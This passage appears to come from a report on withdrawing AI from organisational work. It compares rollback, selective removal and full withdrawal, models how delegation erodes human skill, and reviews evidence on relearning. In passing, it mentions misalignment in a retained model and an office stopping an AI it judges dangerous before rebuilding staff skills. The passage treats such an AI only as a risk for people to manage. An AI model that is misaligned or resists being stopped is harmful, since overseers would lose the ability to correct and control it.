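| Rollback | Medium to high: people take back the hardest tasks, possibly in every function | Very high: the older model makes more mistakes, some of them unfamiliar | High: engineers must stop one model, restore another and limit what it can access | Faults that both models share; mistakes that overseers have not learned to spot |
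| Selective removal | High in the chosen functions, including their hardest cases; low elsewhere | Medium to high: people must check the remaining AI and any information it gives them | High: staff must find every way AI affects the function and keep it out while it runs elsewhere | Faults in AI that still sorts, summarises or pays; linked systems that act too fast; misalignment in the retained model |
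| Full withdrawal | Very high: people need every skill at the same time and in large numbers | Low once complete: inspectors mainly look for hidden use | Very high at first: every system must reach a safe state in a workable order; lower afterwards | Hidden use of AI; essential work left undone; mistakes by tired or unpractised people |

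## Can people regain lost skill while AI is only partly withdrawn?

An office that has 30 experts and needs 50 cannot take AI out of all its high-stakes claims at once. It could take back a few claims a day and hope that the practice rebuilds the skill it needs for the rest. This works only if people gain skill from the work they take back faster than they lose it by leaving other work to AI.

### A model of practice and forgetting

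Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this race with two equations. One is for skill:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is a person's ability to do the work without AI, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is the share of the work delegated to AI. The part before the minus sign is learning, which happens at rate a and only on the share of work that people still do, 1 − D. The factor H + e makes learning slow for people who have little skill to build on. The small constant e, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The factor 1 − H slows learning again as people approach mastery. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at rate b and grows with the share delegated.

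The other equation is for delegation. If everyone delegates the same share, it is:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[c(K − H) + sD]

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and c measures how strongly they respond to that gap. The term sD represents pressure from colleagues who already use AI. The factor D(1 − D) keeps the share D between 0 and 1.

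The skill equation gives a break-even share, which is the most a person can delegate without losing skill. Write g for a(H + e)(1 − H), the speed of learning when people do all the work. Skill holds steady when learning equals forgetting, g(1 − D) = bHD, so the break-even share is:

D* = g / (g + bH)

Skill rises if people delegate less than a break-even share of their work to AI and falls if they delegate more. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model people who learn from their errors. Their break-even share is (1 − H) / ((1 − H) + rH), where H is skill and r is the strength of forgetting compared with learning. At low skill, forgetting is very weak compared with learning, so people with little skill can delegate more without losing skill.

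| Skill H | Break-even share in Park and colleagues' model, a = b | Break-even share in Huang and Vishnoi's model, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% |

The two models differ most for people with little skill, but in both, the break-even share of work done by AI falls as people improve. Someone who is nearly fully competent has little left to learn and much to forget, so they have to do about nine-tenths of the work themselves to stay at that level.

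### What each option does to the delegated share

A pause leaves D, the share of work people delegate to AI, roughly where it is. If people already delegate more than the break-even share, they go on losing skill. They may delegate more during the pause, because the delegation equation depends on how good the existing AI is, not on whether anyone buys more of it.

Selective removal sets D to zero in the chosen functions. Skill in those functions then recovers as fast as it can, while skills in the other functions keep fading. Full withdrawal sets D to zero in every function.

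A rollback lowers K, but people delegate less only if the term in square brackets becomes negative. Park and colleagues set both c and s to 0.5 in their simulations, so K would have to fall below H − D. A person with a skill of 0.8 who delegates 30% of the work would cut back only if K were below 0.5. Real rollbacks probably reduce delegation more than this, because an older model fails at long tasks and people have to take those back. The equations leave out this effect because they treat AI capability as a single number.

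Park and colleagues also report a threshold in a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but ended at about 0.16 when K was 0.9, with the steepest drop at about 0.85. To relate K to real models, they averaged each model's results on four tests, of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, as a fraction of human experts' scores. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96.

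On this scale, rolling back a version or two would not take an organisation below the threshold. One that went back from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4 would still be at it, and the models of late 2026 presumably all score close to the maximum of 1. To get clearly below the threshold, an organisation would have to return to GPT-3.5, which scores 0.57 and which few people would now find useful.

The exact threshold is not very reliable, though. In the equations, full competence without delegation remains stable until K reaches 1. The threshold of 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where random variation makes some people dependent early. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8, and the threshold would probably change if they started at a different level.

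### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues argue that once skill is close to zero, even removing the AI completely cannot restore it in any useful time. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own skill equation gives a much shorter time. If D stays at zero, the time it takes to get from skill H₀ to skill H₁ is:

t = ln[(H₁ + e)(1 − H₀) / ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + e))] / (a(1 + e))

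Raising skill from 0 to 0.5 takes about 4.6/a, where a is the learning rate, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 takes about 1.3/a. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.05, that is 92 and 27 units of time. The paper gives two figures for recovery from near zero. The first is 78 units, which the equation yields for a start at 0.01. The second is about 2,000 units, which assumes that people keep learning at their initial speed from no skill to full skill, whereas in the equation learning speeds up as skill grows.

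Recovery is also no slower than loss. With the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03, the skill of a person who delegates everything takes about 130 time units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01. If a unit is a month, ten years of complete delegation would reduce skill from 0.8 to about 0.02, and eight years of unaided work would restore it. That is far less than centuries, though still longer than a hospital could wait.

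The trap does exist in the model, but it comes from the delegation equation. If people with almost no skill give up AI and then start using it again for 5% of their work, with K at 0.9, they will delegate half their work within about five units of time, long before they have learned much. Recovery therefore fails if people are free to return to the AI whenever it does better than they do, as it nearly always does at first.

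Huang and Vishnoi reach the same conclusion with different equations. When they hold delegation fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. A separate low-skill outcome appears only when people base how much they delegate on how well the AI performs, and more people end up there when the AI is better. These are only models, but both imply that managers who want people to recover their skill have to set the delegated share themselves rather than leave it to each employee's judgement.

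Park and colleagues also simulated rules that make people do part of their work without AI. With K at 0.9, average skill ended at 0.16 without a rule, 0.31 when people did 20% of tasks unaided, and 0.53 when they did 40%. They correctly report that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but 0.31 is well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Even 0.31 depends on an assumption that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. If people do a fifth of those by hand, they delegate 56% of their work, and the skill equation then settles at about 0.26. Where AI can do nearly everything, a 20% rule would preserve much less. Because the simulated people start out skilled, the results show how much skill survives under each rule, not whether people can regain skill they have lost.

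### How well do the numbers fit real people?

Park and colleagues took one result from each of four fields and calculated the forgetting rate, b, that would produce it. They set the learning rate to 1 in all four fields rather than estimating it. Recovery depends entirely on the learning rate, so these four cases contain no information about how fast people recover.

Some of the results also do not measure forgetting. Turkish students who used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on an exam, and the model treats this as a 17% loss of skill. But those students had learned less, not lost a skill they once had.

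The largest test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With internet adoption used as the delegated share, the model fits 102 scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But internet use is a poor measure of delegation, and each round of PISA tests different children, so a falling average cannot show that anyone forgot anything. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish a cause from these data. They also describe the threshold as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet tested the model's predictions about recovery.

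The break-even share depends heavily on the rates of learning and forgetting. For a person with a skill of 0.5, it is 46% with the rates in the simulation, 62% with those fitted to the school scores, and 96% with the forgetting rate from the Polish colonoscopy study and a learning rate of 1. A manager could use the 46% figure to argue for taking back most of the work, or the 96% figure to argue for taking back almost none. The model is useful for seeing that a break-even share exists and falls as people improve, but not for choosing a number.

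### Do lost skills return faster than people first learned them?

The skill equation makes no distinction between a veteran whose skill has fallen to 0.2 and a beginner who has just reached 0.2. Psychologists have long had evidence that the two differ. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an experimenter, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days at the start of the twentieth century. A little over two years later, he practised again for 11 days and compared the two learning curves. In early studies like this one, people could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill in less time than it had taken to learn. The experimenters usually tested only themselves or a few colleagues.

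How much people forget is better documented. The best-known analysis, which Winfred Arthur and others published in 1998, combined 189 results from 53 articles. After a year or more without practice, performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average performer below about 90% of people who had just finished training. Tatel points out that only 2% of the results came from gaps longer than a year. The decline was larger for mental tasks than for physical ones, which fits the pattern among the airline pilots.

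*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports about skills that involve movement, such as surgery or driving. People who stopped practising lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measured accuracy, and after about 13 months if it measured speed. In the skill equation, that would be a forgetting rate of 0.05 to 0.11 a month. The rate Park and colleagues derive from the colonoscopy study, about 0.09 a month, is within this range, so their assumption about forgetting is at least plausible for some skills. Their figure for airline pilots, 0.002 a month, is far lower.

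*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) measured both forgetting and relearning. Twenty-five medical students returned for the experiment a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. None had practised for more than an hour since. They had to close a slit in a thin silicone tube with 12 stitches, then do it again after a break of about five minutes.

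| Median result | After the course | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes |
| Errors | 42 | 56 |
| Quality, from 4 to 12 | 9 | 7 |

On the second attempt, the students were as fast as they had been straight after the course. Quality improved but stayed below its old level, and they still made a few more errors, though that difference could be due to chance. Part of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of a warm-up, which they had been allowed before the original test but not before the later one. Schildt and colleagues caution that experienced surgeons may forget differently and that skill at a harder task might not return so quickly.

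An office that brings back manual work should therefore not rely on speed alone to judge whether skills have recovered. Caseworkers may soon decide 20 claims a day again but still make more mistakes than they used to, and a manager who counts only finished claims would end the retraining too early.

Laboratory research on movement suggests why veterans have an advantage. In *Effects of the amount of practice and time interval between practice sessions*, people who had kept practising after they stopped improving relearned the task more easily later. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* reports that faster relearning did not come from the part of the memory that lasts. If so, how much people remember and how quickly they relearn are partly separate, and a single number like H can't represent both. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning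 in Sensorimotor Adaptation* examines an exception, a kind of learning in which movements are corrected automatically and people relearn more slowly than they first learned.

An organisation should choose its test according to why it might need the skill. In an emergency, staff will not get a second attempt, so the test should measure their first attempt after a long gap. The tenth attempt is more informative for a planned reversal, when staff have time to practise. A caseworker who does badly on the first morning and well by Friday is a good candidate for retraining, but a single test would not distinguish that person from someone who will need a year.

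Given this evidence, Park and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about veterans. It is uncertain how far the evidence applies to judging benefit claims, because most of the relearning studies involve manual tasks that stay the same. The accountants who took about two years to recover had to find out what their software had been doing as well as refresh their memories.

### People who never learned the skill

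The model fits beginners better because they have nothing to relearn. In the skill equation, someone who starts at a skill level of zero takes more than three times as long to reach 0.5 as someone who starts at 0.2.

Teaching helps people regain lost skill, and the equation represents it through e. Park and colleagues compare an e of 0.01, for an institution that has lost its knowledge, with 0.25, for a person who retains some. Recovery from near zero takes 78 units of time at the lower value and 28 at the higher. They conclude that organisations should protect training programmes, documents and apprenticeships. The value of e is a guess, but the conclusion is sensible whatever its true size, since a new caseworker with a good manual and a patient colleague will learn faster than one with only old files.

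An experienced colleague to learn from may be hard to find. MIT describes an economic model in which each person's learning adds to a stock of knowledge that everyone can use. In this model, moderately accurate AI makes people better off, but very accurate AI discourages so much learning that the shared stock can fall past a tipping point. A beginner in an office where nobody has decided a claim by hand for ten years would have little shared knowledge to draw on.

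During a reversal, veterans have to both do the work and teach it, and time spent on one reduces the time left for the other. This is a reason to begin before the organisation urgently needs the skill.

### A staged return

In a staged return, people take back a small part of the work, use it as training, and take back more as they improve. The skill equation gives an estimate of how this would go for someone whose skill starts at 0.2, if the learning and forgetting rates are both 0.05 a week.

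| Share still delegated | Weeks to get from 0.2 to 0.5 | Level at which skill stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 54 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 117 | 0.58 |
| 40% | Never gets there | 0.35 |

The estimates in weeks are only as reliable as the assumed rates, but the pattern holds for other rates too. People can improve while AI does some of the work, but more slowly and only up to a point. An organisation that takes back a fixed share of the work will see early progress and then a plateau. To avoid the plateau, it has to keep reducing the share it delegates to AI as people improve.

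D applies to each person rather than to the office as a whole. Suppose the benefits office starts with 30 experts, who together work 180 hours a day, and sets aside 30 of those hours for teaching. In the other 150 hours, the experts can decide 50 of the 200 high-stakes claims by hand and check the AI's decisions on the rest. If they share the 50 claims equally, each expert decides fewer than two a day, AI handles three-quarters of their claims, and in the model all but the least skilled keep losing skill. If 12 or 13 of them instead decide claims by hand full time, those experts recover quickly and can then teach others. As trainees qualify, the office takes back more claims, until it has 50 experts who decide all 200.

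Beginners should start with easy claims, but an office usually wants to stop using AI on high-stakes claims first. Trainees could instead practise on closed cases with known outcomes, or decide live claims separately while the AI's decision still stands. People learn from doing the task whether or not the office uses their answer. Both options take staff time, but a trainee's mistake wouldn't harm a family.

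The trainees should do this without AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave an AI assistant to a random subset of 354 people solving fraction problems. Those who had it later did worse on their own and gave up more readily, which is a particular problem for anyone relearning a hard skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help while practising logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

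Practice also has to be compulsory. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (2007), Arthur, Day and colleagues trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a naval warfare simulation, then tested them after eight weeks without practice. They offered 76 of them optional refresher videos, and only 22 watched any. The videos helped people with an unfamiliar mission but did not help them retain or regain the skill they had already learned, so watching is a poor substitute for practice. Spreading out the original training worked better. People whose sessions had more breaks between them lost no measurable skill over the eight weeks, while people with more concentrated sessions lost some. For the benefits office, processing claims by hand for an hour every day is probably better than doing so for one long day a month.

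Someone has to decide when each stage of withdrawal ends. In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes that teams working with AI raise or lower its level of autonomy according to measured criteria. A staged return to unaided work could use the same idea. The AI would lose a level each time staff passed an unaided test, and regain it if errors or delays grew too large. Nobody has yet tried Bara's scheme in the field. Bara also expects teams to resist such rules most when the AI is working well, which is when they lose practice fastest.

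A staged return takes months or years, and AI decides most claims for much of that time. This is acceptable if the office is withdrawing AI because it wants its skills back or expects to need them later. If the office is withdrawing AI because the AI may be dangerous, it has to stop the AI first and rebuild its skills afterwards, while claims wait or a simpler system decides them.
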